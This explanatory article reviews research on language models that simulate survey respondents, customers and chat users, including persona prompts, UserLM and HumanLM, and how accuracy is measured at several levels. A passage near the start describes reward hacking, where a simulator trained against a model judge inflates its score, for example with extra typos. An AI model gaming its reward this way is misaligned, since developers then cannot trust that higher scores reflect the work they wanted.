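# How accurately models trained to imitate people reproduce human social behaviour

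## Persona prompts, simulators and the meaning of accuracy

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Because people wrote most of the text it learned from, it can continue a passage in the manner of many kinds of people. Since about 2022, researchers and companies have used models in place of people to fill in surveys, play dissatisfied customers or take part in psychology experiments. A language model in this role is called a simulator. It is still unclear whether simulators reproduce what people believe, feel, choose and do (behavioural accuracy) or mainly the length, tone, slang, punctuation, emoji and formatting of what people write (surface style).

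The usual way to make a model imitate someone is with a persona prompt, a description of the person placed before the question. It can be very short. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) used first-person sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", with similar ones for race, sex, income and age, followed by an unfinished sentence about how the speaker had voted, which the model completed. Other persona prompts contain years of chat logs, hundreds of earlier survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. A simulator that is given this much information about one real person, and answers as that person, is called a digital twin.

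Even small details of the prompt can affect accuracy. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the answers of 340 respondents to a US survey. Moving party affiliation from the end of the respondent's description to the beginning, without changing any facts, clearly raised agreement with the real answers to a question about vaccine oversight in two of the models.

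### How a model learns to imitate people

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model assign a probability to every possible next word in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. The trained model gives a probability distribution $p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$ over the next word (strictly, the next word or piece of a word). To generate text, the computer draws a word from this distribution, appends it and repeats. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but replacing "come" with "eat" reverses that. A persona prompt changes the probabilities in the same way, using a longer text. For example, a paragraph in the voice of a strong Republican makes the name of the Republican candidate a more likely continuation.

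Assistant tuning is the training after pretraining that makes a model helpful, polite and willing to follow instructions. Most simulators today start from a model with this tuning, so they answer more like a good assistant and less like an ordinary person.

Some developers go on to train the model for imitation itself. In supervised fine-tuning they collect what real people wrote, pair each response with its context (a persona, the conversation so far), and train the model to predict the response word by word. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, set out the standard objective, which amounts to maximising

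$$\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid \text{context}, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where the $w_t$ are the words of the real person. Every word has its own term in that sum. Suppose a customer writes a forty-word complaint and three of the words settle whether the customer will cancel. The other thirty-seven terms concern the greeting, the grumbling and the missing capital letters. The objective does reward a correct decision, but most of its terms are about something else.

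In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole responses, a scoring rule grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For a multiple-choice survey, the rule can check whether the response matches the person's real answer. Free text seldom has one right answer, so developers often use a model judge, a second language model that scores the response. The simulator then learns whatever raises the score, which can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises without any improvement in what the developer wanted to measure. For example, if the judge gives higher scores to responses with typos, the simulator will produce more typos.

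### Origins and uses

Argyle and colleagues (2023) called their method silicon sampling. They built one persona for each respondent in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, fill in that persona's vote. The simulated Republican vote share was 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the real respondents; 43.2% in 2016, against 47.7%; and 47.2% in 2020, against 41.2%. They did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022; final version 2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, reran four classic experiments on simulated participants. Then-recent models reproduced three of the findings, including Milgram's on obedience to authority. The fourth relied on participants guessing obscure quantities inaccurately, but most of the simulated ones gave the exact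 melting point of aluminium. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of drawing silicon samples from a newer OpenAI model, GPT 5.4, and both still diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

Social scientists want simulators because studies with human participants are slow and expensive. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers use them. Some substitute simulated answers for human data, some use simulated answers only to choose which experiment to run on people, and some combine a small human sample with a large simulated one and correct the result statistically. Pollsters are also interested, and *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, treats synthetic polling as an emerging survey method. Developers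 of search engines, recommender systems and AI assistants use simulated users to produce training data and test their products.

Simulated people are also used in market research. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research* presents the economist John Horton's case that organisations should simulate the effects of a decision before making it. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reported that investors valued one company selling this service at $2 billion. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) offers some evidence for the approach, describing a test by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated shoppers ranked the products by purchase intent at about 90% of the reliability with which human samples reproduce their own ranking. That may be enough for a firm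 choosing among toothpastes, but the test provides very little information about what one particular shopper will buy.

### The levels at which a simulator can match people

"Accurate" can therefore mean several things, and the cases in this field differ in which one they measure.

| Level | What one compares | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Whether the text reads like a person's | How often judges take it for human writing |
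| Content of one response | The opinion, feeling or request in it, however phrased | A rating of agreement with the real response |
| One individual's choices | The simulator's answers and those of the person it imitates | Share of matching answers, or average error |
| Differences between groups | The gap between, say, younger and older people | Simulated gap minus real gap |
| Spread of answers | How many people in the population give each answer | A distance between the two distributions |
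| Effect of a treatment | The change that a message, price or other intervention causes | Simulated effect minus real effect |
| Outcome of an interaction | How a whole conversation or game ends | Rate of sales, refunds, agreements |

Accuracy can be divided in other ways. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), for instance, also checks whether traits correlate with one another as they do in people, and whether simulated people make the same kinds of mistakes as real people do.

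Simulated text can pass for human writing while carrying less information about its supposed author. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 list four words describing each US party, from the point of view of a given persona, and paid 2,873 people to judge these lists alongside ones written by people. The judges took 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. But they could work out the writer's own party from 60.1% of the human lists and only 52.8% of GPT-3's. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, argue that as models improve, passing such tests increasingly depends on stylistic mimicry.

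### A worked example

The conflict between accuracy for individuals, groups and populations is arithmetical, and would exist even for a simulator that knew the groups perfectly. Suppose half of a population belongs to group A, where 80% would answer yes to some question, and half to group B, where 40% would, so that 60% say yes overall. The simulator knows these percentages and each person's group, but nothing else about them.

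A majority simulator gives every person the most common answer in their group, so it answers yes for everyone in A and no for everyone in B. A sampling simulator draws each answer at random, using the group's true rate of yes answers. A group-blind simulator answers yes 60% of the time regardless of group. For comparison, the last row shows a rule that answers yes for everybody.

| | Yes in A | Yes in B | Yes overall | Right about individuals |
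|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80% | 40% | 60% | |
| Majority simulator | 100% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Sampling simulator | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Group-blind simulator | 60% | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| Yes for everybody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

(The sampling simulator is right in A whenever it and the person both say yes or both say no, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In B the figure is 0.52, and the average is 0.60.)

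The majority simulator is the best possible predictor of individuals here, but it gets the total wrong, removes all disagreement within each group, and stretches the 40-point gap between the groups to 100 points. The sampling simulator reproduces every percentage, but it predicts individuals no better than predicting yes for everybody. The group-blind simulator gets the total right but erases the difference between A and B. Flattening means producing less variety than real people show. The majority simulator flattens within groups, and the group-blind simulator flattens between them.

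The training method also affects which simulator a model becomes. Supervised fine-tuning tends to produce the sampling simulator, because the sum of the log probabilities of people's actual answers is highest when the model gives yes a probability of 80% in group A and 40% in group B. Reinforcement learning with one point per matching answer tends to produce the majority simulator, because in group A always saying yes earns an average of 0.80 points per person, while saying yes at random 80% of the time earns 0.68.

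Models with assistant tuning often behave like the majority simulator even when nobody intended it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer the same question as the same persona 50 times. For 57% of the persona–question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. Pooled over 100 personas, the answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, meaning that 46% of them would have to change for the two distributions to match. When the researchers instead had the model state the population's percentages in a single reply, without personas, the distance fell to 0.22. The model therefore had information about the population that was lost when it answered as one persona at a time. Chapekis and colleagues likewise report exaggerated differences between groups and some near-unanimous answers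 among synthetic survey respondents.

Real simulators can also become more accurate about individuals while matching the population less well. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), a fuller profile of each person improved individual predictions on an immigration question. It made the overall distribution worse because the model, which already answered "Quite good" too often, gave that answer even more. When Huang and Lee rewrote their personas as formal survey records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed better with individuals on the vaccine oversight question, but its distribution moved further from the real one. The other two models' distributions moved closer. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026), which compared simulated office workers with real ones, warns that a simulator can also do the reverse, producing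 a realistic average day while getting each person's routine wrong.

Treatment effects add a further difficulty because an effect is a difference between two sets of answers. A simulator that is ten points too high both with and without the treatment gets the effect right. One that is three points too low without it and three points too high with it overstates the effect by six points, even though its answers are closer to the real ones. In the example of groups A and B, if a leaflet raised yes in B from 40% to 48%, the majority simulator would still answer no for everyone in B and show no effect. If the leaflet raised yes to 52%, the simulator would switch everyone in B to yes, and the simulated total would rise by 50 points when the real one rose by 6.

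*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether models that predict individual answers well also estimate treatment effects well, using a climate-psychology experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small models predicted individual answers with average errors only 7% larger than those of ordinary regressions fitted to human data, but their errors about the effects of the interventions were 2.1 times as large. Adding examples from similar respondents to the prompt reduced individual error in all three models but increased the effect error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. These were cheap models, well behind the best of 2026, so the size of the gap may not carry over to better ones, but low error on individual answers does not guarantee low error on effects in any model.

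Models can reproduce the direction of an effect more accurately than its size. Liu and colleagues replayed 12 published studies on ten models and scored the two separately. The best scores were 0.589 for agreement on whether an effect exists and which way it points, and 0.292 for size, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what unrelated effects would give. A model may also match a published result because it has memorised the study. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet model recognised one of the published experiments in all 20 calls.

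Small errors accumulate over an interaction because each reply changes what comes next. For example, real customers might abandon a tedious support chat with a probability of 10% at each turn, and simulated customers with a probability of 5%. The two groups would be hard to tell apart on any single turn, but after ten turns 35% of the real customers would remain, compared with 60% of the simulated ones.

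### The human ceiling and the simple baseline

People who are asked the same question again a month later sometimes answer differently, because they were unsure, misread it or changed their minds. The human ceiling is how well people agree with themselves, or with one another, on a given measure, and it is the most one can expect of a simulator. In Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 people who answered some questions twice, participants reproduced their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.6 out of 100. A simulator that scores 72.7 on the same test reaches 89% of this ceiling, so it looks more accurate when its score is reported relative to the ceiling.

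In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found that a simple baseline scored higher than the simulator. The baseline ignores the individual and gives everyone the average answer of the other participants. It reached 92.6% of the ceiling, and it also scored higher in the other three datasets they examined. Most people give similar answers to many questions, so a simulator can score well by predicting the typical answer. To measure how well the simulator captured differences between people, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average from the real and the simulated answers. Of the variation that remained, 61.2% was stable from one occasion to the next, which is the ceiling for this stricter measure, and the digital twins explained 5.3%.

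The baseline shows how much of a score is due to the persona, and it can do this even if the average human answer would not be available in practice. Some researchers have left such baselines out because they use human answers to the very question at issue, and anyone who had those answers would not need a simulator. That is a fair point about practical usefulness. The regression that Huang and Lee fitted to the six facts in their personas is also a useful comparison, even though it learned from other respondents' answers, an advantage the models did not have. It agreed with individuals better than the models did in four of six comparisons.

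Each level needs its own ceiling and baseline. For wording, the ceiling in the party-description test was 61.7%, because the judges also doubted many of the lists that people had written. For a population, the ceiling is the agreement between two human surveys. If 60% of a population would answer yes, two random samples of 340 people will typically differ by about three points, so a three-point error should not count against a simulator. For experiments, the baseline is a simulator that finds an effect in every test. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

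## UserLM and training on the user's side of conversations

Developers normally train chat models to produce the assistant's side of a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to predict the user's messages in chat logs. Simulated users are usually assistant models prompted to act like users, and the researchers argued that these are too good at conversation. Real users often reveal what they want bit by bit, phrase it carelessly and leave without saying goodbye, while an assistant playing a user writes tidy, cooperative messages and rarely ends the conversation.

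### How UserLM works

The training data came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Naous and colleagues took 478,498 English conversations from users in 192 countries and removed near-duplicates (one prompt template appeared in as many as 81,196). They trained on about 90% of the remaining 384,336 and made sure no user appeared in both the training and the test data. They started with the version of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B that had no assistant tuning, and used supervised fine-tuning to train it to produce the user's messages. A conversation with three user messages yields four training examples. In three of them, the model has to produce one of the user's messages given everything before it, and in the fourth it has to produce a special end marker after the assistant's last reply.

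UserLM learned to write messages that fit an intent, which is a one-sentence summary of the user's goal, such as getting recommendations of places to see in Algeria. GPT-4o wrote the intent for each conversation. The intents deliberately leave out details because, in early trials, a model given a complete list of requirements just repeated the list. When a model had no intent, the researchers could not steer it towards a task. Unlike a persona prompt, an intent describes only a goal and nothing about the person, so UserLM imitates ChatGPT users in general rather than any particular kind of user.

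The first measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the words people wrote. On 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a separate dataset, UserLM scored 7.42, roughly the score of a model that always splits its probability evenly among seven words, including the one the person wrote. The assistant-tuned version of the same Llama model scored 36.29.

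### Tests against human turns

Six further tests compared UserLM with assistants playing users.

| Test | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o as user | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words that differ between two opening messages | 94.55% | 74.42% | 94.01% |
| Overlap with the wording of the intent | 2.69% | 7.68% | 1.68% |
| Ending the conversation where the person did (0–100) | 63.54 | 1.38 | |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 80.21% | 3.31% | 90.15% |
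| Staying in the user's role | 93.95% | 38.85% | not measured |
| Keeping to the original request | 94.65% | 70.95% | not measured |

The overlap test is a weak measure of whether a simulator spreads its request over several turns, as people do, because a simulator that left out half of its request would also score well. The F1 score for endings is high only if the simulator ends most of the conversations that the real user ended and few of the others.

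In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question about 61% of the time. In the last test, the assistant tries to change the subject, for instance by suggesting they explore unusual musical instruments when the user has asked who sang a certain song. GPT-4o went along with the change in 29% of cases and UserLM in 5%. Real users are probably closer to UserLM here, but Naous and colleagues had no human figures for either test, and some people do get distracted.

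The comparisons by Naous and colleagues support the claim, made in their discussion, that a stronger assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. This is weaker than their most quoted finding, that better assistants make worse simulators. GPT-4o did much worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at ending conversations, staying in role (38.85% against 80.20%) and keeping to the request, but its opening messages were more varied and it copied less from the intent. The two sizes of assistant-tuned Llama also had mixed results. Size helped more consistently when models were trained on users' messages, as UserLM-8b beat a smaller UserLM on all six tests.

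### What the fall in GPT-4o's score shows

Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 tasks to GPT-4o, ten times each. The tasks were maths word problems and short Python programs, so a computer could check the answers. GPT-4o solved 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. They concluded that UserLM, as the more realistic user, gives a better estimate of how the assistant performs in practice.

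The results for the two kinds of task make this doubtful. On the maths problems, the score fell from 85% to 46%. UserLM conveyed only 76.5% of the facts in these problems on average, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o as the user, and every fact was necessary for the solution. On the programming tasks, the two simulators conveyed similar shares of the information (76.6% and 79.1%), and the score fell only from 70% to 63%. Much of the overall fall is therefore probably due to missing facts rather than natural, messy phrasing.

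The experimenters also added some of the difficulty themselves. They discarded any UserLM message longer than 25 words, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem, and they prevented UserLM from ending the conversation. These were reasonable fixes for a small model, but they make its behaviour less informative about real users. Most importantly, no real users tried the same 65 tasks with GPT-4o. The experiment shows that GPT-4o does worse with this simulated user, but we can't tell from it whether 57.4% or 74.6% is closer to what real users would get.

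*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with two of the same authors, gives more reason for doubt. The researchers split the requests in 2,000 WildChat conversations into parts and checked which parts each simulator conveyed. Real users conveyed 96.0% of the parts and UserLM-8b conveyed 64.2%, though real users had an advantage because the researchers had derived the parts from their conversations. UserLM also used 204 words per part, against 34 for real users, and 31.2% of its messages conveyed no part of the request, against 6.9% for real users. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI assistant, was closer to real users on all three measures. However, the two assistants whose pacing the researchers plotted gave 70–77% of the request in the first message, while real users gave 56%.

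Gul and colleagues used reinforcement learning to build a successor, UserLM-2.0, rewarding it for conveying the request and for fooling a detector of simulated users. They counted a conversation as valid if it passed basic quality checks, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the request and fooled at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 13.0% for UserLM-8b, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0 improved mostly by staying on task. A detector trained specifically to recognise each simulator gave its messages a 9.4% chance of being real, down from 25.3% before the reinforcement learning.

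### The case against assistant tuning

Why would a good assistant be bad at playing a user? Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that assistant tuning removes the variety that a model learned from human text. They describe the way people continue a conversation as a mixture over possible speakers,

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

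where $u$ is the next message, $c$ the conversation so far, and $z$ everything about the speaker that affects the message, such as mood, beliefs and goals. A pretrained model learns to approximate this mixture because its training text has many authors. When little is known about the speaker, its continuations vary widely, and more text by one person narrows them down. Assistant tuning rewards a single consistent voice, so the model's personality hardly changes with the context.

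Kang and colleagues had seven pretrained models and their assistant-tuned versions continue real conversations from five collections as the human speaker. For one of them, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B, tuning raised perplexity on people's real messages in WildChat from 3.80 to 5.86 and lowered perplexity on the model's own messages from 7.44 to 2.50. Lower perplexity means the model finds the text more predictable, so the tuned model wrote very predictable text that was unlike what people wrote. A measure of overall overlap between the human and simulated messages, where 1 means indistinguishable, fell from 0.97 to 0.50. The effective number of distinct messages among eight continuations of the same conversation fell from 6.1 to 4.0.

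One example comes from a travel-planning task in which the user had a private list of ten wishes. The assistant opened by asking how the user was doing. The real person said they were fine and thanked it, and so did a pretrained model. The tuned model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

The evidence is less clear about what users do in a conversation than about how they word it. Kang and colleagues labelled each message in a set of booking dialogues by its function, such as giving information, making a request or saying thanks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the pretrained version's mix of functions was closer to the human mix than the tuned version's (a distance of 0.198 against 0.265), but for Qwen2.5-14B the tuned version was closer (0.119 against 0.175). The best result, 0.088, came from what they call a tandem model, in which a pretrained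 model writes several candidate messages and a tuned model picks one without rewriting it.

A pretrained model also needs suitable text to continue. In perplexity tests by Naous and colleagues, the pretrained Llama 3 8B did worse than the tuned version, probably because the tests included opening messages, where the model had only a description of the user's intent to work from. The pretrained version was still the better starting point for training. The UserLM they built from it scored 80.21% with the AI detector, against 56.54% for one built from the tuned version, though the latter kept slightly better to its role and its request.

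Tuning also affects how well models predict people's choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability that models gave to each participant's responses. Tuned models did worse than their pretrained counterparts in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for ordinary instruction tuning, but it grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Overconfidence alone cannot explain the difference, because it would not change how often a model picks the most common human answer, and the tuned models' accuracy fell. Adding the participant's age, nationality and similar details to the prompt made almost no difference to either kind of model.

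Tuning can help models predict the answers of whole groups. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) had 45 models predict what share of a group would choose each answer to questions from 20 datasets. A score of 0 is no better than assuming that all answers are equally common, and 100 is a perfect match. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.34 before tuning and 27.61 after. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, and lowered them where people were most divided. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning adds 6.46 points directly, probably because the model follows the instructions better, and subtracts 1.74 points by narrowing the spread of its predictions.

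These results are compatible because the models had different tasks. Hu and colleagues asked the tuned models to state percentages, and Jang and colleagues found that such models do this better than they answer as one person at a time. A simulated user in a conversation has to speak as one person, so the lost variety matters more there.

### The paired WildChat conversations

In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct comparison between real users and assistant models imitating them. They gave a model the user's first message and the chatbot's reply from a WildChat conversation, had it write the user's next message, and compared that message with the real one on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style. They tested nine models and 50 prompts on 2,000 conversations, then three of the models on 100,000. They scored most measures by correlation,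 which shows, for example, whether the model wrote longer or more polite messages in the same conversations where people did.

The correlations were low for every model, and giving the simulator up to ten earlier turns did not raise them. The simulators were especially bad at ending conversations. In the set of 2,000, 62% of the real users left after the chatbot's first reply, but the simulators carried on in 87–99% of cases and predicted endings worse than a coin toss would.

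The correlations are low partly because people are unpredictable. Twelve of the researchers tried the same task, and their messages matched the real ones no better than the models' did in vocabulary, meaning or style. The models clearly fell short of the researchers in grammar and in predicting when a user would leave.

The simulators most closely matched users who already wrote like them. They matched users better when the first message was long and polite, and worse when it contained typos or abuse. They also did better on story-writing than on programming. A company that tests a chatbot on such simulators will therefore learn more about how it handles polite, fluent writers than about how it handles other users.

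Ivey and colleagues also compared three pretrained models with their tuned versions, and their results gave little support to the case against assistant tuning. The pretrained models were better at ending conversations, but no better, and sometimes worse, on style and the other measures. One possible reason is that the prompts were written for models that follow instructions, while Kang and colleagues gave their pretrained models plain transcripts. In addition, Kang and colleagues mainly measured whether simulated messages as a whole resemble human ones, while Ivey and colleagues measured whether each message resembles the one a particular person wrote. A simulator can do well on one of these measures without doing well on the other, as in the example of groups A and B.

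## HumanLM and the gap between tone and opinion

A model trained to predict users' words, like UserLM, could learn how people phrase things without learning what they think. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HUMANLM* that this usually happens. They trained a simulator, HumanLM, by rewarding it for expressing the same opinions, feelings and aims as a particular person, whatever the wording. They then compared it with a model trained to imitate the same people word by word.

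### How HumanLM works

Someone who dislikes a plan might write "not a good start" one day and "bad idea" the next, but supervised fine-tuning counts only the version they wrote as correct. A model can also learn a user's emojis and favourite words but miss the user's sarcasm.

Wu and colleagues therefore describe a response by its latent states, which are short statements of what it expresses, such as empathy for the victims of a fire. If $M(y)$ is the set of states in the real response and $M(\hat{y})$ the set in the simulated one, the aim is to minimise

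$$\sum_j \left|\,\mathbb{1}[s_j \in M(\hat{y})] - \mathbb{1}[s_j \in M(y)]\,\right|$$

which is the number of states that the simulated response leaves out plus the number it wrongly adds. The states belong to six dimensions.

| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | Loyalty has to be earned |
| Goal | What the person is trying to do with the response | Offer support to the poster |
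| Value | What the person thinks should matter | Fairness matters more than efficiency |
| Stance | Agreement or disagreement with something specific | Somewhat disagrees with a carbon tax |
| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | Mild irritation at the government |
| Communication | The tone and structure of the message | Blunt, with little explanation |

A person's stance may not follow from their values. For example, someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real. Communication is the closest of the six to surface style, but it concerns whether someone argues directly or asks questions more than which words they choose.

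Training starts from the small open model Qwen3-8B and consists of two tasks. In the first, the model reads a user's profile and, say, a news post, then makes four attempts at describing the user's likely states on one randomly chosen dimension. A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, compares all four with the user's real response and gives each a score from 0 to 1. It scores them together because it distinguishes poorly between descriptions when it scores them one at a time. It might give full marks to "direct, without explanation" even though "directly mock politicians with sarcasm" describes the response better. In the second task, the model reasons in writing about the user's states, decides which to emphasise and then writes the full response, which the judge also scores. Reinforcement learning makes the better attempts in each group more likely. In the tests, HumanLM does only the second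 task.

The first task is needed because an overall score doesn't show which state was right. Suppose a real comment about a wildfire shows empathy for the victims, opposes the government's policy and is sarcastic. If the judge scores only these three states and weights them equally, three simulated comments that each match a different one will get the same score.

| Simulated comment | Empathy | Opposition | Sarcasm | Overall |
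|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consoles the victims and praises the policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Opposes the policy in a dry, factual tone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Defends the policy by mocking its critics | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

The training algorithm compares each response with the others in its group, so equal scores provide no training signal. Training therefore doesn't favour the second comment, even though it is the only one with the right opinion. When the model writes only the stance, "opposes the policy" gets a high score and "supports the policy" gets a low one.

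To show that this matters, Wu and colleagues compared copies of HumanLM saved during training with copies of a model trained on the overall score alone. HumanLM's response scores covered about twice as wide a range, which they attribute to broader exploration. But any model that improves more during training will cover a wider range, so the benchmark results are better evidence.

### Results on Humanual

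The benchmark, Humanual, contains about 216,000 responses by 26,000 users in six datasets. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a profile of each user from up to 20 of their earliest responses. Each profile covers demographics, interests, values, communication style and statistics such as typical response length and frequent words. The chat dataset has no profiles because its users could not be identified reliably. The test posts are newer than the training posts, except in the chat data, where the models are tested on later turns of conversations they trained on.

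Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the tests. It picked out one to three key points in the real response, rated how well the simulated response matched each, averaged these ratings and subtracted a penalty for irrelevant or contradictory material. The scores below are out of 100.

| Dataset | Real responses | HumanLM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 43,273 YouTube comments on BBC and CNN videos | 9.55 | 7.92 |
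| Book | 40,136 Amazon reviews by 209 frequent reviewers | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| Opinion | 45,716 Reddit comments on whether a poster behaved badly | 25.6 | 23.8 |
| Politics | 50,273 comments on political blog posts | 12.6 | 10.9 |
| Chat | 29,334 messages to ChatGPT, from WildChat | 6.08 | 5.83 |
| Email | 7,577 emails from the energy company Enron | 6.71 | 5.90 |

HumanLM beat the best alternative on every dataset, by a relative average of 16.3%, but its average score was still only 13.2. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate the real responses through supervised fine-tuning lowered its score from 9.5 to 6.5.

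HumanLM's score of 13.2 rates how closely its responses match people's own, not the percentage it gets right. A response that makes one of a person's three points and adds an unsupported one could score close to zero, and the judge's instructions reserve scores above 80 for outstanding matches. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people would not reproduce their own responses exactly, but they did not measure how close people would come. We therefore can't tell how much of the remaining gap a better simulator could close.

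### Did the imitators get the tone right?

Wu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned imitator matched users' tone well but often produced the opposite opinion. They base this on reading samples and give no count, but they also had the judge score each of the six dimensions separately, which allows a partial check.

| Reddit opinions | Stance | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 38.8 | 16.2 |
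| Fine-tuned imitator | 22.7 | 7.9 |
| HumanLM | 49.9 | 20.4 |

The imitator was much worse than the untrained model on stance, as the claim predicts, but also much worse on communication, which includes tone. It scored worse than the untrained model on every measure, and its communication score was the lowest of any model in four of the six datasets. It may still have copied slang and punctuation well, since the judge did not score those.

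On the chat dataset, however, the imitator beat the untrained model on all six dimensions. UserLM, which Wu and colleagues also tested on this dataset, came closer to the claimed pattern. It beat the untrained Qwen model on communication (7.8 against 5.3) but scored lower on the other five dimensions, including stance (3.2 against 4.1). UserLM started from a different model, though, so its training on users' messages may not explain these differences.

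The imitator's low scores may have other causes. Its responses tended to be too long, and the judge penalises extra material even when the opinion is right. Supervised fine-tuning also tends to produce the sampling simulator from the example of groups A and B, which matches individuals less often than the majority simulator does, and Humanual measures only how well responses match individuals. Wu and colleagues weakened this effect by making the models' wording less random in the tests. They leave the diversity of simulated responses to future work, so HumanLM could match more individuals while reproducing less of the range of opinions among them.

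Training on separate states did not always help with stance either. On the political blogs, a model trained only on the overall score did better on stance than HumanLM (24.4 against 22.7).

All these scores depend on a judge inferring a belief or emotion from what someone wrote, and nobody asks the writer whether the inference is correct. If a model judge misses a joke, HumanLM learns to reproduce the misreading. To reduce bias, Wu and colleagues used different judges for training and testing. A third judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, ranked the models in the same order on the political blogs. HumanLM also did slightly better on a measure of text similarity that needs no judge, averaging 45.7 against 43.7 for the model trained on the overall score with the same written reasoning, but the two were level on the Reddit opinions.

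### The study with participants

In a further study, 111 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared simulated replies with their own. They first answered questions about their values and how they handle conflict, and the researchers used the answers to make a profile. Each person then read one of 79 Reddit posts and wrote a reply of at least 40 words. One post was by a father who had cancelled a family holiday because his stepdaughters hid his daughter's passport. Finally, participants rated how similar three simulated replies were to their own.

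HumanLM's reply was the most similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for Qwen3-8B with written reasoning and 27.9% for the model trained on the overall score. With three simulators, chance would give each about 33%. HumanLM's advantage was statistically significant, but one of the other two replies was closer in most cases. The study did not include the fine-tuned imitator, so it provides no evidence about whether imitators get the tone right and the opinion wrong.

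The paper's introduction reports that 55.9% of the 111 participants rated HumanLM's reply as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, but the results section gives 68.6%. The lower figure is more likely to be correct, because 62 of 111 people is 55.9%, while no whole number of people out of 111 gives 68.6%.

The number of participants is also uncertain. The abstract of *HumanLM* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 37, one for every three of the 111 comparisons. The study's instructions mention people who had done the task before, so 37 people may have made all 111 comparisons. If so, the significance tests overstate the certainty of the result, because they treat each comparison as coming from a different person.

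### What the profiles contribute

Real profiles are often incomplete. *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators*, a follow-up by Choi, one of HumanLM's developers, tested a remedy on the Reddit opinions. During training, each of the five profile fields had a 60% chance of being hidden from the model. This raised HumanLM's score by 15% even when it had the full profile in the tests, which suggests that the original version relied too heavily on details of the profile. When the new version had only one field, it kept 86–90% of its full-profile score. When each line within the fields had a 90% chance of being missing, it kept 92% of its score, compared with 84% for HumanLM without this training.

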